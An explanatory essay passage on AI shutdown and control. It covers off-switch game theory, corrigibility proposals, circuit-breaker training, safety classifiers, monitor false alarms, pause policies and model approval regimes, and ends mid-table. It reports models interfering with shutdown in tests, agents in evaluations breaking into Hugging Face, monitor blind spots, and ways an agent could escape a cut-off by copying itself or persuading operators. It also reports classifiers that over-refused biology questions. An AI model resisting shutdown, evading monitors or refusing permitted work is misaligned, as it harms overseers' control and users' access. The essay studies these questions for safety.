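Utility indifference and safe interruptibility both try to make the agent neutral about the switch. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues looked for an agent with a reason to keep the switch. Their robot tries to do what is best for a particular human but isn't sure what that is, so it can learn from her decision to switch it off.

The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. She knows U, but the robot has only probabilities for its possible values. The robot can act without asking, which is worth U, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer to her by proposing the action and letting her decide whether to switch it off. If she is rational, she allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative, so deferring is worth the larger of U and 0.

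For every possible value of U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must hold for the averages, so

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the payoff the robot expects from deferring, and the right side is the payoff it expects from the better of its other two options. Deferring is therefore never worse. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, because the human will then sometimes correct a mistake.

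Suppose the robot estimates a 90% chance that an action is worth +10 and a 10% chance that it is worth −20. Acting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Deferring to the human is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, because the human blocks the action in the bad case, so the off switch is worth 9 − 7 = 2 to the robot.

People make mistakes, though. Let ε be the probability that the human makes the wrong choice in either case. She then allows the good action with probability 1 − ε and the bad one with probability ε, and deferring is worth

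0.9 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.1 × ε × 20 = 9 − 11ε

This exceeds 7 only if ε is below 2/11, or about 18%. If the robot is 99% confident, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1ε, so the limit on ε falls to about 2%.

| Confidence in +10 | Act | Switch off | Defer to a perfect human | Highest error rate at which deferring wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | 0 | 5 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 0 | 9 | 18% |
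| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0% |

A robot with a very unreliable human would switch itself off if it were 50% confident in its action, but would bypass her and act if it were 90% or 99% confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think bypassing the human is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery without an adult shouldn't give the child an off switch.

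They also give a formula for the case where the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

gain from deferring = σ² × k − |μ| × p

Here k is how strongly the human's choice responds to the true value of U, and p is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. If she pressed the switch at random, k would be zero. The robot would learn nothing about U from her choice, so it would gain nothing by letting her decide.

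A designer can make a robot more willing to defer by making it less sure what its owner wants, but a robot with no idea what its owner wants can't propose anything useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Uncertainty beyond that made it more willing to be switched off but less valuable, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

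The model also makes the human the robot's only source of information about U, and the robot defers to her only as long as it has something to learn from her. If it could learn U in some other way, it might do better to disable the switch, learn U and then decide for itself.

### Mistaken beliefs and private information

Soares and colleagues objected to relying on uncertainty a year before the off-switch game. In their example, programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction but leave it unsure what produces satisfaction. The agent would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because it is certain about the goal itself, which the programmers got wrong.

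Ryan Carey developed this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the broader theory behind the off-switch game. It describes a robot that learns a person's goals while helping with them. Carey showed that programming errors in the robot's beliefs about possible goals can remove its reason to obey. In the example above, suppose the action is worth −20 but an error has made the robot certain that it is worth +10. Because the robot considers no possibility in which the human is right to object, it treats her objection as a mistake rather than as evidence.

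An off switch is most useful when a robot is confidently wrong, but in the off-switch game, such a robot has the least reason to obey it. Carey proposed looking for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, carefully checked module works. Such a module resembles the independent circuit AECL eventually added to the Therac-25.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, treat corrigibility as following an overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. The second condition matters because an agent could defer to every decision while choosing what its overseer sees.

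The off-switch game assumes that the human knows at least as much as the robot about the value of the action. Andrew Garber and colleagues dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). They found that without it, a robot may do best to bypass the switch even when it shares the goals of a perfectly rational human.

For example, a robot offers to run a program. Only the robot knows whether it is the old or the new version, and only the human knows whether she has a backup of her files. All four combinations are equally likely:

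| | Backup | No backup |
|---|---|---|
| New version | +10 | +5 |
| Old version | +10 | −20 |

If the robot always asks, a human without a backup would get an average of (5 − 20) / 2 = −7.5 by saying yes, so she says no. The average result across the four cases is then (10 + 0 + 10 + 0) / 4 = 5. If the robot runs the new version without asking and asks only about the old one, she can infer from a request that the version is old, and the average rises to (10 + 5 + 10 + 0) / 4 = 6.25. The robot therefore serves her best by sometimes acting without permission.

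With unlimited communication, the robot could solve this problem by telling the user the version. But Garber and colleagues found that a limited channel can make the robot defer less often than no channel at all. In practice, AI systems may know much that their users don't, and a user can't easily distinguish a robot that bypasses her for good reasons from one that is confidently mistaken. Asking every time lowers the average payoff by 1.25 in the example, which may be worth accepting to spare her from having to make that distinction.

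### Thornley's shutdown problem

In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley returned to agents that aren't necessarily trying to serve anyone. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes his scenario, in which an agent can press a shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent others from pressing it. Thornley assumed, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), that they don't depend on which other options are available, and that it plans by working backwards from the end. He proved that such an agent prevents shutdown if it expects to achieve more by running, causes shutdown if it expects to achieve more by stopping, and leaves the button to others only if it happens to value the two equally.

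In response, Thornley drops the assumption that the agent can compare all outcomes. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. The agent would prefer an hour of good work to an hour of bad work, and a day of good work to a day of bad work, but would have no preference between an hour and a day.

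Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. An agent that is exactly indifferent between an hour and a day would choose the day if someone added even a tiny bonus to it. An agent that lacks a preference between them would still lack one with that bonus.

Thornley shows that, under some further conditions, the agent compares plans as if nothing it does could change how long it will run. Suppose it can leave the button alone, with a 50% chance of running for an hour and a 50% chance of running for a day. Or it can spend some effort blocking the button, which reduces the chance of an early shutdown to 1%.

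| | Result after an hour | Result after a day | Ordinary expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Block the button | 5 | 9 | 8.96 |

An ordinary agent blocks the shutdown button because doing so makes it much more likely to run for a day instead of an hour. Thornley's agent compares only results from runs of the same length. Blocking the button gives a worse result whether the run lasts an hour or a day, so the agent doesn't block it. It can still work hard, because better work improves the result at every length.

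Thornley's answer avoids the awkward balancing of utility indifference, but it relies on resistance setting back the agent's work at least slightly. If blocking the button also improved the work, the agent could still block it. It is also unclear whether developers can train a large model to have such preferences. Thornley and colleagues reported encouraging results in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, but with simple agents moving around a grid.

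### Proposals and tests since 2025

Several recent proposals put obedience ahead of the agent's task instead of balancing the two. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) criticises common training methods for merging every norm into a single score, because a large enough gain on the task could then outweigh obedience. Nayebi's framework keeps the scores separate and gives obedience and limits on the agent's impact priority over the task. He proves that this gives exact corrigibility in one round of the partially observable off-switch game. Over many rounds, with imperfectly learned scores, he proves only that the probability of a violation stays below a bound.

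*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which an AI system assists a person. In this case, the person's message to the system includes an instruction to shut down. The title combines Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' uncertainty with Thornley's incomplete preferences, and adds non-Archimedean utilities, under which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. With such utilities, no amount of useful work could justify blocking a shutdown.

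Soares and colleagues saw a danger in giving any such aim absolute priority. An agent that has to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Nayebi's limits on impact may help, but they too would have to be defined correctly.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a way to turn nearly any goal into a corrigible version. The agent predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could prevent all changes to its goals without losing any reward, and chooses actions by that prediction alone. Preventing a change then gains it nothing, because the prediction already assumes that it could. The agent also has to be myopic, maximising the prediction for its current action without planning to raise later ones. Hudson got corrigible behaviour in grid worlds and from language models given the rule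 in their instructions. The language-model result shows that a model can follow the rule when told to, but not that it can have the rule as a goal.

Nayebi also proves that if attackers can modify an agent freely, no general procedure can decide whether the modified agent will ever violate corrigibility. A procedure can still check whether the agent does so within a fixed number of steps.

Some tests since 2025 have found that certain AI models interfered with attempts to shut them down. *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites one such test, by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish. Researchers disagree about whether the interference comes from a tendency toward self-preservation, a trained habit of finishing tasks, or confusion about which instruction takes priority.

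### The difference from a factory button

A model that blocks its shutdown is still running, whether it does so out of confusion or in pursuit of a goal, so the dispute matters less to the person responsible for the system than it might seem. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy, because clearer instructions might resolve confusion but would do little about a goal that the model pursues better by staying on.

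A bread slicer has no such goal, so machinery standards can concentrate on the button, the wiring and the person using the machine. The usual estimate of how likely an off switch is to fail when needed assumes that faults arise at random. For an AI agent, that likelihood may instead depend on how much the agent would lose by being switched off, and may be highest when its goals or beliefs are most mistaken.

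An operator can reduce this problem by cutting power or network access from outside, which doesn't require the agent to cooperate at that moment. But an agent that foresees the cut could act earlier, by copying itself elsewhere or persuading the operator not to cut it off.

Steamboat crews tied down their boilers' safety valves because the crews gained by it. With an AI agent, the machine itself may gain from disabling its off switch, if only because it is more likely to achieve its goal while it is running.

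## Automatic cut-outs for language models, 2023 to 2026

A fuse is an attractive model for controlling AI because, unlike an off switch, it doesn't depend on somebody using it or on the agent letting them. Developers have tried building automatic cut-outs into language models and around them. Some companies have also promised to stop developing more powerful models if the models' abilities pass a set limit before the safeguards are ready.

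### "Circuit breakers" inside a model

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through dozens of layers of calculation. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, which researchers call a representation of the text.

Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests. A model trained this way can often still write the harmful answer, and users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the refusal. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to make the harmful answer itself fall apart. They used one set of harmful answers and another set of text that the model should go on handling as before, such as ordinary conversations. They ran each example through the original model and through the copy they were training, and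 adjusted the copy to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = a × max(0, cos(h₀, h)) + b × ‖g₀ − g‖

Here h₀ and h are the original's and the copy's representations of a harmful answer, and g₀ and g are their representations of a harmless text.

The first term, the rerouting loss, is the cosine between the original model's representation of a harmful answer and the copy's, with any negative value counted as zero. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose a representation had only two numbers, and the original model represented a harmful answer as (3, 4). Before training, the copy also has (3, 4), so the cosine is 1. If training moves the copy's representation to (4, −3), the cosine is (3 × 4 − 4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0. The later layers then receive a representation unlike the one they use to continue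 the harmful answer, so the answer tends to break off or turn into nonsense. Pushing the cosine below zero would not reduce the loss any further.

The second term, the retain loss, is the distance between the two models' representations of harmless text, so it penalises any change in those representations. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and gradually shifts weight to the retain loss until the two are equally weighted.

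Zou and colleagues tested two small open-weight models with harmful requests, both plain and combined with nine kinds of attack. After circuit-breaker training, the average share of requests the models complied with fell from 77% to 10% for Mistral-7B and from 38% to 4% for Llama-3-8B. Scores on general ability tests fell by less than 1%. But the models refused harmless requests more often, with refusals in a sample of real conversations rising from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, soon argued that these tests may have overestimated the method's robustness.

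"Circuit breaker" is a loose name for this method, because the training permanently changes the model, so nothing trips and nobody can reset anything. It is more like rebuilding a machine so that one dangerous movement jams. Zou and colleagues also tried something closer to a real breaker, a small classifier called a probe that checked the model's representations as it wrote and stopped the answer if any token looked harmful. In a smaller set of tests, the better of their two probes cut compliance from 81% to 14% for Mistral and from 33% to 7% for Llama, almost as much as rerouting did. But the attacks in those tests were not designed to get past the probe, which made them easier to stop. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since deployed probes.

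### Classifiers around the model

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, describes classifiers, separate models that read a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Anthropic first writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow, such as help with college chemistry homework, and what to block, such as help with making chemical weapons. A language model then generates examples from these rules to train the classifiers.

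According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It increased the computation needed to produce an answer by 23.7%. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

The next version had to use less compute. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, began with a classifier that reads each reply together with the request. It missed less than the earlier system but used 50% more compute. They then put a smaller classifier in front, which used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on only around 10% of the traffic. If the large classifier uses 3 units of compute per conversation, the average falls from 3 to 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3. An alarm from the small classifier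 only sends the conversation to the large one, so its designers can let it trip easily without annoying many users.

The first check in the final system is a probe, which needs little extra computation because it reuses numbers the model already computes. The whole system increases computation by about 1%. In a month of real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of conversations. Testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious weakness. Anthropic reported all these figures and has a commercial interest in them, but it published its methods.

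A chatbot's cut-out can reduce the service instead of stopping it. When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the system hands the request to a less capable model. Some cars similarly limit engine power when they detect a fault, so that the driver can still get home. The fallback makes false alarms less disruptive, so Anthropic could set the classifier's threshold very low. At launch, it blocked Fable 5 from answering almost all biology questions, because it judged that a single missed weapons project could be catastrophic. In *Classifier Fallback & Billing*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) call the checks "deliberately conservative". Anthropic's early data showed fallbacks in under 5% of sessions, though Tech Jacks Solutions notes that nobody had independently verified the data.

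In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Most of the biology fallbacks at launch had therefore been unnecessary by Anthropic's later standard. Professional biologists still got the weaker model for virology, toxicology and molecular design, and the false alarms were a considerable burden for them.

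### When users switch the checks off

Programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at first had to approve each command before the agent ran it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stopped reading what they approved. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so a low rejection rate doesn't prove carelessness. But 25% of interactive sessions started with the permission prompts bypassed, much as householders once put coins behind blown fuses.

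Anthropic responded with a classifier that approves routine actions and blocks risky ones. In Anthropic's tests, as reported by the blog gu-log (2026), the first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions, and adding a second stage reduced this to 0.4%. The second stage also raised the share of missed violations from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. A second stage that reviews only the actions flagged by the first can clear false alarms, but it can't catch anything the first stage missed.

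An automatic cut-out that misses one overreach in six is still better than an approval prompt that the user has disabled, and it may be better than one the user approves without reading. The same miss rate would be poor for a device that guards a lathe.

### A thousand false alarms

Suppose a company runs AI agents a million times, and 10 of the runs are dangerous. A monitor catches 90% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

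- True alarms: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The monitor classifies 99.9% of harmless runs correctly, but only about one alarm in 112 is real. If each alarm takes half an hour to check, staff spend about 500 hours finding nine dangerous runs.

A second check might filter out 99% of the false alarms and keep 90% of the true ones. That would leave about 10 false alarms and 8 true ones, which a small team could handle. But the two checks together would catch only 81% of the dangerous runs.

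The share of alarms that are false depends mostly on how rare dangerous runs are. If 1,000 of the million runs were dangerous, the same monitor would produce 900 true alarms and still about 1,000 false ones. A test in which half the examples are harmful is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a company will get in daily use. Therac-25 operators got used to pressing "P" without investigating, and staff who see a hundred false alarms for each real one could easily do the same.

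Checking the same run several times helps less than one might expect, because a monitor can miss the same attacks each time. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports a test in which Anthropic's monitor looked for 40 simulated attacks in each of ten trials. It caught 8 in every trial and evidently had blind spots for another 20, which it never caught. If it had had an independent 50% chance of catching each attack in each trial, only about one attack in 1,000 would have escaped all ten.

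### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

With so many false alarms, it matters what staff do when they can't tell whether an alarm is real. On 27 June 2026, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in an evaluation. The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In July, agents in OpenAI's evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

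OpenAI then made pausing the default response to some alerts. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a procedure in which probes check every token that a model produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. An alert about a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams, who have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

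The monitoring covers reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, a model OpenAI was then preparing for release, it covers all tool use. OpenAI estimates that monitoring an activity increases the compute required by roughly 20%. This is far more than the 1% for Anthropic's chatbot classifiers, but an investigator has to follow a whole sequence of actions.

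The rule resembles fail-safe design in that OpenAI's staff pause an agent when in doubt, without first having to prove that it is dangerous. But a person has to make the pause, so the agent keeps running if nobody answers the page. A true fail-safe version would stop the agent automatically after 30 minutes unless somebody had cleared the alarm, much like a train's vigilance device. It would also stop the agent if the monitor failed.

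The two periods add up to an hour, longer than the 45 minutes in which Knight Capital lost over $460 million. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the monitors were not running on the evaluations involved, but that OpenAI's current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This is somewhat reassuring, but the estimate is probably too favorable because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. Reading the chain of thought is also of limited use because, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, other research has found that it doesn't always accurately reflect a model's goals.

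OpenAI says that it eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, and its products already have an automatic stop. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a monitor halts an Astra task that may involve unauthorised actions. OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes halt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, the user may then be able to review the action and continue. The person who resets the stop is therefore someone who wants the task finished and may not understand why it was halted.

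### Promises to stop at a threshold

Some companies also have a written policy meant to act like a fuse on AI development as a whole. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to put stricter safeguards in place. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not do so in time. The original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

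Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.
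- The US government had moved slowly on AI safety and had come to favour competitiveness.
- One company might be unable to provide the safeguards for the highest levels alone. A RAND report had found that the strongest standard for protecting model weights was "currently not possible".

It also argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. Shapero (2026) quotes the passage in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*. In a statement reported by Firstpost, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition".

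The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces some hard commitments with public goals that Anthropic will grade itself on. Anthropic must also publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Some of them conclude that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything, and ask why others should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep.

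A fuse's rating depends on the wire, so an electrician who installs thicker wire can properly fit a larger fuse. Anthropic gave no comparable reason, since it did not claim that its models had become safer to scale. Unclear measurements normally call for a lower rating, and Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases.

The argument about competitors is better. A dangerous AI model could hurt people everywhere, so a pause by one company leaves most of the risk in place if its rivals continue. Fuses do not have this problem, because a fuse protects a house even if none of the neighbours has one. But any company can make the competitor argument at any time, and it is most persuasive when competition is fiercest, which is also when companies are most likely to skimp on safety.

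Anthropic says it developed its classifiers partly to comply with the earlier policy, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. The policy seems to have worked as a deadline for engineers, but it couldn't hold the company to a pause it no longer wanted. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Frequent revision is reasonable for a new technology, and publishing each version lets outsiders object. But unlike the locked valve of 1852 or the Type S fuse, a voluntary policy lets whoever gains from a higher limit raise it.

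OpenAI's threshold did lead to a slowdown. On 7 August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. As with the 30-minute rule, doubt was enough to trigger the pause. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

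OpenAI had set the threshold, run the tests and decided when to resume. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the slowdown as a good sign and said that companies need to give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) adds that nothing guarantees they will take that time.

### Looking for the current

None of these cut-outs measures anything as closely tied to the harm as current is to the heating of a wire. A classifier estimates how closely a text resembles examples of harmful text, but the same text can be useful or dangerous depending on who reads it, and the requester's intent can't be determined from the text alone. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the germ the vaccine protects against.

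Probes are somewhat more like fuses, because the representations they measure cause the model's text, as current causes heat. But the harm still depends on what somebody does with the text. Capability thresholds resemble fuses less, because they rely on predicting from test results what people might do with a model months later.

The comparison works best for agents, whose actions can be harmful in themselves. An operator can count how many files an agent deletes or how much money it spends, and cut it off at a fixed limit without judging what it was trying to do. But like a household fuse, this limit lets through small amounts that can still do serious harm. For example, leaking one password may do more damage than deleting a thousand temporary files.

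Stopping a chatbot is usually safe because the user loses only an answer. Pausing a training run delays it and costs money. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished.

The cut-outs also differ in how much cooperation they need. A separate classifier can block a reply without the model's cooperation, but chain-of-thought monitoring works well only if the model writes down its real reasoning. A threshold policy works only as long as the company it restricts keeps following it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can leave out the classifier, so for those models only changes to the weights have a chance of lasting.

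## Approval and restricted access for AI models, 2017 to 2026

When someone asks how to break into a hospital's network, a classifier can't distinguish the hospital's security team from a gang planning to extort the hospital. Prescription rules address a similar problem by controlling who can get a drug, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI similarly controlled who could buy access to the hacking abilities of their best models.

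Calls for "an FDA for AI" usually ask for a government agency that must approve a model before anyone can sell it. Restricting who can use a product is a separate control, and either can exist without the other. The FDA approved the contraceptive pill Opill, and anyone can buy it without a prescription. In 1937, doctors prescribed Elixir Sulfanilamide although no agency had approved it. No agency has to approve the most powerful American AI models of late 2026 either, although their makers test them and vet some of the customers.

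People can also support one control and oppose the other. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay in the newsletter Out of Control, rejects approval but calls it reasonable to give cybersecurity defenders early access to powerful tools.

### An agency to approve models

Andrew Tutt, then a lawyer at the US Department of Justice, made an early case for requiring approval of algorithms. His essay *An FDA For Algorithms* (2016) begins with a Google self-driving car that hit a bus in California that February, and whose engineers were unsure how much the car was to blame. In a law review article of the same name, Tutt (2017) argued that criminal law and lawsuits would deal poorly with harm from complex algorithms, and that only expert review before sale could keep unacceptably dangerous ones off the market.

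In *An FDA for Algorithms*, Tutt gives the proposed agency three powers. It would classify algorithms by design, complexity and potential for harm. It could keep an algorithm off the market until trials had shown it to be safe and effective. It could also restrict how people used companies' products and require the companies to disclose information.

Later proposals focus on foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop based their proposal on the FDA's rules for high-risk medical devices. The developer would have to prove that its model was safe, and the regulator would keep checking the model throughout its life. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* argues that voluntary commitments have already failed, because AI companies have broken them.

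*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out an approval scheme for only the largest AI projects. A developer would need approval before a large training run and again before release. The first approval is a little like the permission a drug company needs before it tests a new drug on people. It makes sense if a model could do harm before anyone sells it, for example if someone steals its weights.

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell were more cautious in their 2024 paper *An FDA for AI?*. They define approval regulation as a government licence that depends on experiments the developer must run. It works best when officials can define the product, when experiments can reveal its dangers, when those dangers are limited to its users, and when one company is responsible for it. Frontier AI fits all four of these conditions poorly. Carpenter and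 Ezell didn't rule out approval, and thought better testing methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could make it more workable.

### Objections and replies

The FDA approves a drug for stated uses, but a language model has no such list because the same model drafts wills, tutors children and writes software. The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation* concludes that FDA-style review suits finished applications, where a regulator can check whether a product does its job safely. The FDA already reviews medical AI this way and had approved more than 800 devices by May 2024. The institute thinks it may be impossible to identify every potential harm from the underlying model in advance. It suggests borrowing from financial regulators, who watch for risks to the whole system, and requiring developers to at least document their training data.

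An agency could test for a few dangers that threaten everybody, such as substantial help with a biological weapon, without examining every use. Drug approval doesn't cover every use either, since doctors can prescribe off-label. But a doctor judges each off-label prescription, while people who find a new use for a chatbot usually don't consult anyone.

Clinical trials also have an endpoint, an outcome that researchers choose beforehand, such as how many patients are free of infection after ten days. It is less clear what a trial of a general-purpose model should count. Suppose the agency chose serious failures, meaning answers that give usable help with an attack. If a model really failed once in a million requests, the chance of seeing no failure in 3 million random requests would be

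(1 − 1/1,000,000)^3,000,000 ≈ 0.05

Three million tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the failure rate was below one in a million. No drug trial could be that large, but a company could afford to send a chatbot that many requests. However, attackers search for a request that works and use it repeatedly, rather than sending requests at random.

A regulator could respond by hiring attackers, as AI companies already do, and requiring safeguards to withstand them for a minimum number of hours. Safes are rated similarly, by how many minutes they should withstand a skilled burglar with power tools. This would provide a useful measure of how hard the safeguards are to break, though it wouldn't prove safety.

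Another objection is that AI products change after release. When Anthropic retrained its biology classifier in August 2026, customers got different answers from Fable 5 although the underlying model was the same. An agency would therefore have to approve the safeguards along with the model. US law has offered a partial solution for medical software since 2022 by letting the FDA approve a plan for future changes together with the device, so the maker doesn't have to reapply while it follows the plan. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* also calls for repeated checks of how AI performs where it is used, and for special ways of evaluating language models. Advance approval suits small, predictable updates but would help less when a company replaces its best model every few months.

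In the United States, requiring approval may also conflict with freedom of speech. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that a drug-style process for tools that generate speech looks like a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before anyone has heard it. Supporters could reply that a rule about hacking ability restricts what a model can do, regardless of the opinions it expresses. Courts would have to decide, and would probably be more likely to uphold a narrow rule than one covering all models.

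### Review without approval

In late 2026, none of the main laws in the United States, the European Union or California required developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model.

The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The framework reportedly does not yet cover open-weight models, which nobody can take back after release.

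The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can order changes or have a model withdrawn, but the developer doesn't need permission to release it. The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that selects job applicants, require an assessment before sale. These rules have not yet taken effect, and in most cases the company that makes the system will assess it itself.

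California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. The state can fine a company that breaks its own published rules. SB 53 is closer to a labelling law than to drug approval, because it helps outsiders check a company's claims but doesn't let officials keep a model off the market.

### Who gets the restricted models

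Anthropic's first scheme limited access to a list of customers. In early April 2026 it released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, only to members of a programme for defending important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Cloud companies that supplied the model also applied the list. AWS said in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) that only organisations on an initial allow-list could use it. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 2 June, when Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations.

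Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic had made wider access depend on building good enough safeguards. A week after the expansion, Anthropic decided its safeguards were good enough and began selling the same model in two forms. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the September versions. Anyone can buy Fable 5.1, which will look for flaws in software. Its safeguards send requests for penetration testing (breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses), exploit writing and life sciences research to a less capable Opus model. Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards, available to vetted customers, at first only in the United States.

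The restriction is therefore in the safeguards, and a model's name is a poor guide to what it could do without them. In a test of hacking scenarios that Anthropic published with *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%, while Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off.

Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product can also use the restricted model without prompting it directly. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that they can have Mythos 5 scan their code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but can't ask the model to write an attack. This resembles a drug that only clinics administer, which patients benefit from but can't take home.

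OpenAI added two tiers to its Daybreak scheme in August 2026, days after delaying its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates as companies tightened their safeguards. The table compares Daybreak with the tiers in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as of October 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Conditions |
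|---|---|---|---|
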